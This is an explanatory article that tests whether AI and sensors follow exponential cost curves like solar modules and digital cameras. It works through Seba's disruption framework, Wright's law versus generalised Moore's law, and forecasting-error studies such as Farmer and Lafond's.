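# Do artificial intelligence and sensors follow the same cost curves as solar power and digital imaging?

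## The claim that AI and sensors follow an exponential cost curve

A cost curve shows how the cost or price of a fixed unit of a technology, such as a watt of solar capacity or a megabyte of memory, changes over time or as total production grows. For many technologies, this cost has fallen by a roughly similar percentage each year, in some cases for decades. Forecasters use such curves to estimate when a new product will become cheap enough to replace an older one. Solar panels and digital cameras are standard examples, and some forecasters add artificial intelligence (AI) and sensors, the devices that turn light, motion, distance or temperature into data.

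Tony Seba's *Seba Technology Disruption Framework* (2016) discusses AI, sensors, solar power and digital imaging together. It is a fifteen-page primer, with endnotes from 2017, on how new technologies overturn markets. Seba is an entrepreneur and author who has taught at Stanford Continuing Studies. He also co-founded RethinkX, a think tank that still uses the framework for its forecasts. *Toward a Practical Theory of Technology Disruption* (Seba, Arbib and colleagues, 2025) expands the framework with data from more than 1,000 historical cases.

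### Seba's argument

Seba uses "disruption" to mean that new products create a new market and thereby weaken, transform or destroy an existing one. His explanation begins with cost curves. Each technology improves at its own rate, which he says forecasters should measure per dollar, in a unit that suits the technology (dollars per kilowatt-hour for batteries, for example). Convergence, in his terms, happens when several technologies have improved enough per dollar for engineers to combine them into a product that nobody could have sold earlier. He argues that Apple and Google brought out the iPhone and Android within months of each other in 2007 because bandwidth, digital imaging, touchscreens, computing, data storage, cloud services, lithium-ion batteries and sensors had all become good enough and cheap enough at about that time.

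The new product then displaces the old one. It may start worse than its rivals but improve faster, as personal computers did, or start better but more expensive and then fall in price, as smartphones did. Either way, a forecaster who knows the relevant curves can in principle predict roughly when this will happen.

Seba counts sensors among the technologies that combined to produce the smartphone, and both sensors and AI among those behind the Nest thermostat, which detects whether anyone is at home and learns the household's habits. The current web version of RethinkX's *Seba Technology Disruption Framework* states that every converging technology has a cost curve which the forecaster must track and project forward, so the method needs a rate of cost change for both sensors and AI.

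Seba does give rates for several technologies. Solar modules went from about $100 per watt in 1970 to about 33 cents in 2017, an improvement of 11.4% a year. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, is equivalent to growth of about 41% a year. Under Hendy's law, which a Kodak employee formulated in 1998, pixels per dollar in digital imaging grow by 59% a year. That compounds to a factor of about one million over thirty years, and Seba draws a lesson from it for Kodak, where Steve Sasson built the first digital camera in 1975. At that rate, a $100 camera in 2005 would match one that would have cost $100 million in 1975.

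Seba then extends the claim: "Other exponential technologies include sensors, artificial intelligence, 3D printing and DNA sequencing." The paragraph ends there, without a unit, yearly rate or endnote, although his solar, battery and imaging figures each have a unit and a rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) assembled cost records for 66 technologies, including DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by an average of about 57% a year over 13 years of data. Sensors, AI and 3D printing are not among the 66. So Seba's claim about AI and sensors was an assertion when he made it, though it may have been correct.

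Seba also gives general caveats about cost curves that are relevant to extending them to AI and sensors. Rates of improvement can slow, temporarily or permanently; he notes that the internal combustion engine has not materially improved in decades. Rates can also rise, as they did for lithium-ion batteries, which improved by about 14% a year for some 15 years and then by about 20% a year from 2010 to 2016. He also cautions that the main driver of a curve matters. For solar power, he identifies the main driver as the volume of modules shipped, with time playing a lesser part.

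### What "exponential" means

In everyday use the word means "very fast", and Seba, who takes the concept from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, uses it in much that way. The mathematical meaning concerns shape. A cost falls exponentially when it falls by the same percentage each year, whatever the percentage. Farmer and Lafond write this as

p(t) = p(0) · e^(μt)

where p(0) is the starting cost, t is the number of years and μ is the constant rate of change, negative for a cost that falls. On a chart with a logarithmic cost axis the result is a straight line. Their data show how little the shape alone implies about speed. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year across 79 years of records. That is exponential too, and at such a rate the cost takes about 35 years to halve.

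Seba observes that Kurzweil never clearly separated exponential technologies from the rest, but emphasised those that double their performance every year or two. Azeem Azhar, a writer on technology, set a much lower threshold in a podcast from Microsoft (2021), an improvement of at least 10% every year, compounded. Solar modules meet Azhar's threshold but fall well short of the pace Kurzweil emphasised. Polyester fibre also meets Azhar's threshold, since its cost fell by about 11% a year over the 13 years in Farmer and Lafond's table. Calling AI "exponential" is therefore a claim about the speed of improvement as well as the shape of the curve, and the speed should be given as a number.

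### Putting the three rates on one scale

Seba's three figures need to be converted to a common measure before they can be compared. The solar figure is a yearly fall in the cost per watt, while the other two are yearly gains in what a buyer gets. A cost can fall by at most 100%, which would make the product free, but gains have no upper limit.

The conversion takes two steps. If a dollar buys a fraction g more each year, then after one year a single unit costs 1/(1 + g) of what it did before, and the yearly fall is

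d = 1 − 1/(1 + g).

The halving time, the number of years the cost takes to fall by half, is

h = ln 2 / ln(1 + g), or equally h = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d).

The price of solar modules in 2017 was 0.33/100 = 0.0033 of the price in 1970, 47 years earlier. The 47th root of 0.0033 is about 0.886, so each year's price was on average 88.6% of the previous year's.

| Curve | Seba's figure | Yearly fall in cost | Halving time | Improvement over ten years |
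|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules, dollars per watt | 11.4% fall | 1 − 0.886 = about 11% | 0.693 / 0.121 = about 5.7 years | about 3.4 times |
| Moore's law, computing power | 41% gain | 1 − 1/1.41 = about 29% | 0.693 / 0.344 = about 2 years | about 31 times |
| Hendy's law, pixels per dollar | 59% gain | 1 − 1/1.59 = about 37% | 0.693 / 0.464 = about 1.5 years | about 103 times |

Judged by how long each took to halve in cost, digital imaging improved about four times as fast as solar power. The figures Seba printed side by side, 59% and 11.4%, suggest a ratio of about five because the first is a yearly gain in pixels per dollar and the second is a yearly fall in cost. Reading 59% as a yearly fall in cost leads to a larger error. A pixel would then become more than 7,000 times cheaper in ten years, whereas Hendy's law implies about 100 times. The gap between the two measures widens as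 rates rise. If a dollar buys ten times as much after a year, that is a gain of 900% per dollar but a 90% fall in cost.

As Farmer and Lafond describe it, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The table's entry for Moore's law converts that prediction into a cost by assuming that the price of a chip stays the same. In Farmer and Lafond's separate series for transistor cost, the cost fell by about 39% a year, faster than the table implies.

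### Cost, price and the vocabulary of AI

Cost is what a producer spends to make one unit, and price is what a buyer pays for it. The two diverge when a seller widens its margin or sells at a loss to win customers. Farmer and Lafond call both "cost" because most of their data series are costs and only a few are prices, and they accept some extra noise from mixing them. The difference needs more care with AI, because outsiders can usually see what a company charges but can only estimate what it spends.

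An AI model is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called parameters. Training sets the parameters by exposing the model to large amounts of data, and the developer pays for it before the model brings in any revenue. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request, which costs money each time. Some developers publish the trained parameters, making the model "open-weight", so any company with suitable computers can host it and compete on price. The developer of a closed model controls who may sell access to it. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Two models with similar scores are considered roughly equal in ability, at least for tasks of that type.

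Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies commonly bill by the token. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates, can have different prices. Some models also generate "reasoning" tokens before they answer, which the customer pays for as output but does not see in the answer.

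### Four tests for the comparison

Showing that AI or sensors follow the same kind of cost curve as solar modules and cameras requires four things: a stable unit of measurement, a long record, a known cause for the trend, and a projection that has held up. Much of the reasoning behind these conditions comes from Farmer and Lafond's work on how well cost trends predict later costs.

A stable unit measures the same thing at the start and end of a cost curve. Farmer and Lafond call the search for such "invariant units" a problem throughout technology forecasting. The kilowatt-hour is a stable unit for electricity, although the expense of cleaner and safer generation has affected the prices of coal and nuclear power. Television prices are harder to compare over time because the quality of the sets has risen so much.

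A token is a less consistent unit than a kilowatt-hour, because two models can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens and generate different amounts of reasoning to reach an answer. OpenAI therefore warns customers that a lower price per million tokens may not mean a lower total cost. Seba did not specify a unit in 2016, but RethinkX has since proposed two for machines that combine sensors with AI. RethinkX's *disruptive economics of humanoid robots* uses dollars per hour of machine labour, and its *insights into humanoid robotics* uses tasks per hour per dollar. Either would work as long as the hour or the task represents the same amount of work from one year to the next. The problem is more basic for sensors, which include laser scanners on cars, motion chips in phones and many other devices. These share no natural unit, so each type needs its own cost curve.

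The length of the record matters for a reason that Farmer and Lafond state exactly. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year brings a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks pile up over time. Suppose a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, scaled by the technology's own year-to-year volatility, is then

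(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets represents accumulated future shocks, which more past data can't remove. The τ²/m represents the added error from estimating the trend from a limited number of years. For a projection ten years ahead, five yearly changes give 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, and thirty give about 1.07 × (10 + 3.3) = 14.3. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is about twice as large with the short record. Seba's solar figures span 47 years, but public per-token prices for language models go back only to the early 2020s. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have more erratic costs, so a steep curve requires a longer record.

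Forecasters who know why a cost is falling know what has to continue for the trend to continue. If volume drives the price of solar modules, as Seba holds, a projection by calendar year works only while shipments keep growing at their old pace. For cost curves in general, he lists about ten contributing factors, including investment, research, manufacturing scale, competition and standards. Such a long list gives little guidance on which factors would drive down the cost of AI. It is also hard to identify the cause from past costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on elapsed time with forecasts based on cumulative production and finds that their errors are highly correlated. When the two methods make similar errors, the accuracy of either is weak evidence about what makes the cost fall.

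The remaining test is whether the trend predicts later costs. Farmer and Lafond test this by hindcasting. They choose a past date, fit the trend to the years before it, forecast the years after it, and compare the forecast with what happened. They did this for 53 of their 66 technologies, excluding 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. Crude oil and nuclear electricity were among those excluded, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose. Their results therefore describe technologies already known to be improving.

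Seba's Kodak example does not meet this standard. The forecast starts from Sasson's 1975 camera but relies on a law that Hendy formulated in 1998, so nobody at Kodak could have made it at the time. RethinkX has made real forecasts, and its *Predictions* lists those from 2009 to 2014 that the company regards as borne out, but they concern energy and transport and include no cost curve for AI or any sensor.

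## Cost falling with time and cost falling with output

Seba gives a yearly rate at which solar module costs fall, which treats cost as depending on time, but he also says that shipments are the main driver, which implies that cost depends on output. The two models can fit the same past prices almost perfectly, but their forecasts differ as soon as output stops growing at its old pace.

### The two formulas

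Generalised Moore's law is the model in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−μt)

This is the exponential curve from the previous section, with C₀ as the starting cost and μ now written as a positive number. Output does not appear in the formula, so cost falls at the same rate whether producers make a thousand units a year or a million.

Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, is the model in which unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles:

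C = C₀ · X^(−b)

X is cumulative output (every unit made so far), C₀ is now the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply cost falls as X grows. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate.

Theodore Wright published the relationship in 1936, based on the costs of building aeroplanes. Economists have often interpreted it as "learning by doing", in which workers and managers improve with practice, so each unit takes less effort than the one before. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. The term "learning rate" is still used, although it suggests a cause that the formula does not include.

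Early studies of manufacturing put the learning rate at about 20%. At that rate, each doubling of cumulative output leaves 80% of the cost, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If cumulative output grows by 30% a year, the cost after one year is 1.3^(−0.32) = 0.92 of what it was, a fall of about 8%. Cumulative output then doubles every 2.6 years, and the cost halves in a little over eight years.

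If the growth of cumulative output then slows to 10% a year, cost falls by only 3% a year, because 1.1^(−0.32) = 0.97. After ten years, cost is 74% of its starting level, compared with 43% if growth had continued at 30%. A forecaster who had fitted generalised Moore's law to the earlier period would still predict 43%. If yearly output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the last. An industry whose cumulative output equals ten years of current production needs ten more years to double it, and another twenty to double it again.

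### Why both laws fit the same records

In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed that the two laws become indistinguishable when output grows exponentially. The proof takes a few lines. Let cumulative output grow at a constant rate r, starting from X₀:

X(t) = X₀ · e^(rt), so that t = ln(X/X₀) / r.

Put this expression for t into generalised Moore's law:

C = C₀ · e^(−μ · ln(X/X₀)/r) = C₀ · (X/X₀)^(−μ/r).

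This is Wright's law with b = μ/r. The derivation makes no assumption about why cost falls. Suppose university research cuts the cost of a product by 8% a year and its makers learn nothing from production. If cumulative output grows by 30% a year, an analyst who plots cost against output on logarithmic axes will find a straight line and report a learning rate of 20%. If output grows by 60% a year, the analyst will report a learning rate of about 12%, although the research is the same. A good fit to Wright's law therefore cannot show that volume causes the decline.

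*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) assembled costs and output for 62 technologies and found that cumulative output rose roughly exponentially in almost every case. It also estimated b directly for each technology, and the estimates agreed closely with μ/r. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* repeated the comparison with a different statistical method and reached the same result. Six of its 51 technologies illustrate the identity here, with the paper's logarithmic rates converted to yearly percentages.

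| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative output | μ/r | b estimated directly | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Photovoltaic (solar) modules | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 43% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
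| Milk (United States) | 2% | 0.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 83% |

The match is loosest for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose output grew most erratically. A high learning rate need not mean rapid progress, because it depends on how fast output grows as well as how fast cost falls. Milk has by far the highest learning rate in the table, although its cost fell most slowly. Its cumulative output takes about a century to double, and declines of 2% a year add up to more than 80% over that time. However, the milk series records a measure of performance instead of cost, and its b depends heavily on an estimate of all the milk produced before the record began.

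Cumulative output also smooths out the irregularities that might separate the laws, because one bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. If yearly output grows at about 10% with random swings, the growth rate of cumulative output swings only about 22% as much. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 63 percentage points for output but 21 for cumulative output. Even industries with booms and slumps can therefore have an experience curve that looks much like a plain time trend.

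### Which law forecasts better

One law might still forecast better than the other, since output never grows perfectly smoothly. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on their 62 technologies, whose records ran from 10 to 39 years. The six were the two laws, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula in which cost depends on yearly output (economies of scale), and two formulas that combine cumulative output with either yearly output or time. They ran hindcasts with each formula and measured the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

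The formula that combined time with cumulative output fit past data well but forecast so erratically that it was dropped from the comparison. Sahal's identity would lead one to expect this, because when two explanatory variables move together, a regression splits the effect between them almost arbitrarily, and the split does not hold in new data. Of the remaining five formulas, Wright's law forecast best, with generalised Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew somewhat faster with the forecast horizon, a difference of borderline statistical significance at the 5% level. The economies-of-scale formula did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative output carries some information that yearly output lacks.

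In the same data, forecast errors varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas. For projecting a cost, the choice between the two laws therefore matters much less than whether the technology has a steady cost record.

Nagy and colleagues forecast costs from a trend line fitted through all the past data. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead and treat every shock as lasting. If a shortage raises a price by 20% this year, the trend-line forecast returns to the old line, while Farmer and Lafond's forecast, a random walk with drift, resumes falling from the higher level. Farmer and Lafond found that their method was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. They used only the five most recent yearly changes for each forecast, which allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead for their 53 technologies. Their test supports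 the view that cost trends persist, but it used no output data, so it cannot show whether production volume sustains those trends.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* then brought output back in and put both laws in random-walk form. It covers 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no output data, and electric ranges, whose output did not grow. The test gave Wright's law a considerable advantage because its forecasts used actual future output, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. For solar modules, the two laws implied almost the same future trend, with logarithmic declines of 0.1209 and 0.1213 a year.

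In a business-as-usual forecast, time predicts cost nearly as well as output does, and it doesn't have to be forecast itself. The choice between them matters when someone proposes to change output. If Wright's law is causal, a subsidy that doubles cumulative output sooner also lowers cost sooner. Under generalised Moore's law, the subsidy buys more units but doesn't change the cost trend.

### How fast forecast errors grow

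Each term in Farmer and Lafond's formula for the expected squared error,

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

has a simple origin. As before, τ is the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the record. Call the typical size of a yearly shock K. Over τ years, τ independent shocks arrive, and because the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute τK².

The estimated trend is the average of m past changes, so its variance is K²/m. Projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ, which adds τ²K²/m to the variance of the forecast. Future shocks add τK², for a total of K²(τ + τ²/m). The two contributions are equal when τ = m, so uncertainty about the trend adds more error than future shocks when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

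The factor in front accounts for K also being estimated from the same few years. It is 3 with four yearly changes and 2 with five, and it approaches 1 as the record lengthens. With only three yearly changes, the expected squared error is infinite.

Real errors turned out larger. When Farmer and Lafond compared the expression with their forecasts, it captured the growth of errors over time but understated the squared errors by about half. Their explanation is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. They allowed for this with one extra parameter, θ, which they set at 0.63 for all technologies. At long horizons it multiplies the squared error by

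(1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) = about 1.9.

This part of the model is less well supported than the rest. They chose 0.63 because it matched the observed errors, but the values they measured in individual technologies averaged only about 0.25.

The corrected formula gives a wide range of forecasts even for solar modules, which have an unusually long and steady price record. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes up to 2013, with an average logarithmic decline of 0.10 a year and a volatility of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 17 + 8.8 = 25.8, and the correction for runs raises it to about 47. The typical error is the square root of 47 times 0.15, or 1.03 in logarithms, which is a factor of 2.8. The central forecast was a price at 18% of its 2013 level, and one typical error in either direction gives a range from about 7% to 51%. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost at least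 as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%.

Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer records, raising m from 4 to 16, roughly as they should if each technology keeps the same underlying trend. If trends had shifted often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Beyond about eleven years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, which suggests a bias at long range, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

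### Does volume cause the decline?

The economist William Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014) that learning curves cause serious problems in the energy and climate models that rely on them. He objected that an estimated learning rate includes technical progress unrelated to output. It also includes the effect of buyers responding to lower prices, since falling costs raise sales and sales raise cumulative output.

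Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate his model in a compact form. Cost falls for two reasons, true learning at strength b and outside progress at a yearly rate a. Demand also grows for two reasons, a lower price, to which buyers respond with elasticity ε, and an outside trend d. (An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% price cut raises sales by about 1%.) Price equals cost, and everything grows exponentially. An analyst who relates cost to cumulative output alone will then measure not b but

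b(measured) = (a + bd) / (aε + d).

A product with a true learning rate of 10% has b = 0.152. If outside progress cuts its cost by 3% a year, outside demand grows by 10% a year, and the elasticity is 1, the measured value of b is (0.03 + 0.0152)/(0.03 + 0.10) = 0.35, a learning rate of about 21%. A government that relied on this estimate when paying for one extra doubling of output would expect the cost to fall by about 21%, but the extra doubling would reduce it by only 10%. With no true learning, the measured learning rate would still be about 15%.

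The formula gives the right answer when there is no outside progress (a = 0). The bias remains even if demand does not depend on price (ε = 0), because the measured value is then b + a/d. An analyst can add a time trend to the regression to capture outside progress, but this works only if output has grown unevenly enough to separate its effect from the time trend, and in most peacetime data it has not. Lafond and colleagues report that in Nordhaus's own data, adding a time trend often changed the estimated learning effect by more than a factor of ten.

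The objection shows that learning rates from ordinary data are a poor guide to how much extra production would lower costs, but true learning could still be large. Measuring it requires a case where output rose for reasons unrelated to cost and then stopped rising.

Lafond and colleagues studied American war production in the 1940s, when the military ordered equipment according to battlefield needs. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and American factories later made about two-thirds of all the equipment produced by both sides. The War Production Board's 1940 criteria for placing contracts had included price, but its March 1942 criteria were only fast delivery, saving the best facilities for the hardest items, and favouring firms that needed little new machinery. Output also rose and fell sharply. Ford started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached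 400 a month by September and had cut production drastically by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling during the cutback, as one would expect if accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

They assembled three sets of records and estimated the effect of cumulative output with and without a time trend. The table below shows their coefficients as learning rates.

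| Records | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost early and late in the war, 523 munitions products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend inflates the learning rate in all three sets, as expected from Nordhaus's argument, and nearly doubles it in the two that measure cost or price. But a learning effect remains when the trend is included. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

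This is the best evidence here that volume can lower cost, though its three parts are not equally strong. The labour records are the most robust, but they count hours and leave out machinery, so part of the fall may reflect heavier investment in equipment. The contract prices are the weakest. The effect of experience disappears when the analysis allows each branch its own time trend, but the margins of error are too wide to rule out the original estimate. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much of each product factories had made before the war, and other plausible estimates raise the share of the fall attributed to outside progress to as much as 70%.

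Earlier research on single factories also conflicts. A study of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car. Lafond and colleagues say the B-17 result does not hold across their wider data.

Even a firm estimate from the war would be hard to apply elsewhere. "Experience" in the study includes anything that grows with cumulative output, such as research that companies fund because they expect to sell more, and Lafond and colleagues had no product-level data on research spending. Wartime factories mostly repeated fixed designs, while chips, solar modules and cameras pass through many generations. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products, and for some there was hardly any. The study therefore shows that volume mattered for a broad class of manufactured goods in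 one period, but it does not provide a learning rate for any other technology, and the causes of the solar decline and of cheaper AI need separate evidence.

### Technologies whose costs did not fall

Nuclear power and solar modules came into use at almost the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells powered the satellite Vanguard I in 1958. By 2013 the inflation-adjusted price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had, according to Farmer and Lafond, risen by a factor of two or three. The price of coal moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years and ended near its 1890 level.

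Operators kept building reactors while the cost per kilowatt-hour went up, so cumulative output can grow without bringing cost down. Neither law predicts which technologies will behave this way. Both laws need a rate estimated from past costs, and in 1958 there were hardly any. Expert judgement was not a reliable substitute, since forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

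Farmer and Lafond excluded some technologies for lack of improvement, including nuclear electricity, combined-cycle gas turbines, Brazilian ethanol, petrol and refined sugar. They judged improvement from the whole record, including years that a forecaster partway through it could not have seen. The error formula leaves out the risk that someone choosing among young technologies will pick one that does not improve.

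The way the data were selected limits what statistical tests can show. Most of the data in all three forecasting studies come from a database that researchers built from whatever cost series they could find, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* warns of a strong sample bias because many of the series come from published experience curves. Analysts have little reason to publish a curve for a product whose cost did not fall. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of cost and output data, which excludes any product that failed sooner, and they note that output rarely fell much in the series they had. Sahal's identity holds in growing industries like these, where the two laws are hardest to tell apart.

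About three-quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics and metals, many of them from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only four belong to their hardware group: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. The costs of all four fell much faster than those of the typical chemical and were far more volatile, so the general error formula is based mostly on products that behave quite differently from computers or sensors.

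## Solar modules and digital cameras

Seba's two main examples are solar modules and digital cameras, and there is much more evidence for the first. Price records for solar modules go back decades, and some researchers have analyzed the causes of the decline. For cameras, Seba relies on Hendy's law, which began as a chart of one company's products in one country. He applies it to a time well before that company sold any digital cameras.

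### The price of a watt

A solar module is a sealed panel of connected cells. Manufacturers rate each module by the watts it delivers in a standard test under light of 1,000 watts per square metre, roughly as strong as bright midday sun. Dividing the price by this rating gives dollars per watt, and a watt means the same for a module made in 1980 as for one made today.

Our World in Data puts the price of solar modules at $106 per watt at the start of its record and $0.38 four decades later, a fall of 99.6%, or about 13% a year. *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) gives a series in euros, which falls from €25 in 1980 to less than €0.50 in 2014. That is a factor of 50 in 34 years, or about 11% a year, which matches Seba's rate for 1970 to 2017.

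Swanson's law relates the same decline to output. It is named after Richard Swanson, who founded the solar manufacturer SunPower, and is Wright's law with a learning rate of about 20%. The estimates accompanying both price records above are also 20%, while the series in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gave 23%.

Other estimates vary more. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), a review of studies that relate module cost to cumulative output alone found an average learning rate of 23%, with the highest estimate about four times the lowest. Adding other explanatory factors lowers the figure, so Nordhaus's objection applies to solar power too. In an analysis by Louwen and van Sark that the paper cites, the learning rate dropped from 21% to 15.6% in a model with three factors. After ten doublings of cumulative output,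 a 21% rate leaves about 9% of the original cost, and a 15.6% rate about 18%.

The decline has also paused at times. In the mid-2000s, subsidised demand, especially in Germany, outgrew the supply of purified silicon, the raw material of most solar cells. Silicon prices rose roughly tenfold, and module prices stopped falling for about four years even though shipments grew fast. Then new silicon plants opened, the financial crisis weakened demand, and module prices fell steeply from 2009.

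In 2006, in the middle of the shortage, Swanson forecast that modules would cost less than $1 per watt by 2012, and they did. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction* contrasts his forecast with other studies of the period, which combined experience curves with expert opinion and described $1 as realistic by 2030. Farmer and Lafond's method would have done badly during the shortage. A forecaster who used it in 2008 would have started from a price inflated by the shortage and missed the rapid catch-up that followed.

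More recently, prices have instead fallen faster than costs. Chinese manufacturers built so many factories that by 2024 they could make far more modules than the world was installing. Export prices in 2025 were around 10 US cents per watt, and several of the largest producers were losing money. Part of the latest price drop therefore reflects shrinking manufacturers' margins, so it overstates how much production costs fell.

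### What made modules cheaper

An experience curve relates a product's cost to output without modeling the product itself. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) instead built an engineering model of a module's cost. They determined how each variable in the model had changed and calculated how much each change had lowered the cost.

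A much simplified version shows how this works. If a module costs a dollars per square metre and converts a fraction η of the light that hits it into electricity, its cost per watt is

C = a / (1000 · η).

Suppose a falls from $200 to $100 while efficiency rises from 10% to 15%. The cost then falls from $2.00 to $0.67 per watt, a saving of $1.33. How much of that came from efficiency depends on the order of the calculation. Changing efficiency first saves $0.67, half the total. Changing it second, when each square metre is already cheaper, saves only $0.33, a quarter of the total. Logarithms avoid the problem, because the two effects then simply add up:

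ln 3 = ln 2 + ln 1.5, or 1.10 = 0.69 + 0.41.

On this basis, efficiency accounts for 37% of the decline. The percentage of a cost reduction attributed to any one cause depends on a rule like this for dividing up joint effects.

The full model breaks down the cost per square metre by factors such as the amount of silicon used, the price of silicon, the cost of other materials and the size of the factory. For 1980 to 2012, Kavlak and colleagues found that rising efficiency was the largest single engineering cause, accounting for almost 25% of the decline in cost. The curve must therefore have come from several moderate improvements together rather than a single invention.

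Kavlak and colleagues then asked which of three activities had brought about these improvements: research and development, economies of scale (larger plants that make each module more cheaply), or learning by doing. Public and private research contributed most over the whole period, though economies of scale came close to matching it after 2001. Learning by doing mattered less than either.

This ranking complicates Seba's view that volume drives the solar curve. Larger sales led companies to build bigger plants and spend more on research, and both lowered costs. MIT News, reporting on the study, stresses that government policies to expand the market played a critical part. But if most of the effect came through investment, the way output grows matters as well as the amount. A subsidy that persuades manufacturers to build larger factories should reduce costs more than one that only keeps old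 factories busy, even if both add the same number of modules to cumulative output.

Martin Green, who has worked on silicon solar cells since the 1970s, objected to the whole method. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (2019), he argues that it overlooks "the 'butterfly effect' of serendipitously interacting people and events", without which solar power would probably still be expensive. An engineering model can show that larger factories saved money, but not whether anyone would have built them if particular engineers, investors and officials had never met. Green's argument is hard to test because solar power has only one history. It is a reason for caution when applying solar's learning rate to another technology, where the same engineering opportunities might exist without anyone taking them up. It casts less doubt on the solar trend itself, which has continued through large shifts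 in the countries and companies leading the industry.

### Why a small, identical unit helps

Nuclear power also received decades of public support, but its costs did not fall. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) describes subsidies as the start of a possible feedback loop, in which lower prices increase demand and higher demand reduces the cost of production. Higher demand reduced production costs for solar modules but not for nuclear power, a difference the paper explains by the much simpler technology of a solar module.

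Small size and repeated production also help solar costs fall. A typical large module produces about 400 watts, so it takes 2.5 million of them to match the one-gigawatt capacity of a single large reactor. A manufacturer that finds a cheaper way to make a module can use it on the next few million, and if the change turns out badly, the loss is small. A reactor builder may wait years for the next chance to apply a lesson, often on a different site under different rules. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* reports that small-scale generators such as wind turbines and solar modules tend to have higher learning rates than large coal or nuclear plants.

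*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) puts the argument about simplicity into mathematical form. In its model, a technology consists of components that depend on one another, so engineers who change one component must redesign a cluster of d components together. Each attempt gives every component in the cluster a new, random cost, and the engineers keep the new design only if the cluster as a whole is cheaper. Once the cost c is already low, an attempt succeeds only if all d components come out cheap at the same time, and the chance of this is proportional to c^d. A successful attempt saves an amount proportional to c. The average saving per attempt is therefore proportional to c^(d+1), which means that after t attempts

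c is proportional to t^(−1/d).

If the number of attempts grows in step with cumulative output, cost follows Wright's law with b = 1/d. A cluster of three components gives a learning rate of about 21%, and a cluster of ten gives about 7%. Nobody has counted the clusters in a real solar module, so the resemblance between 21% and Swanson's 20% means little. In this model, progress is slower when each part of a design constrains many others, as in a reactor, where changing one system can require changes to cooling, shielding and safety equipment.

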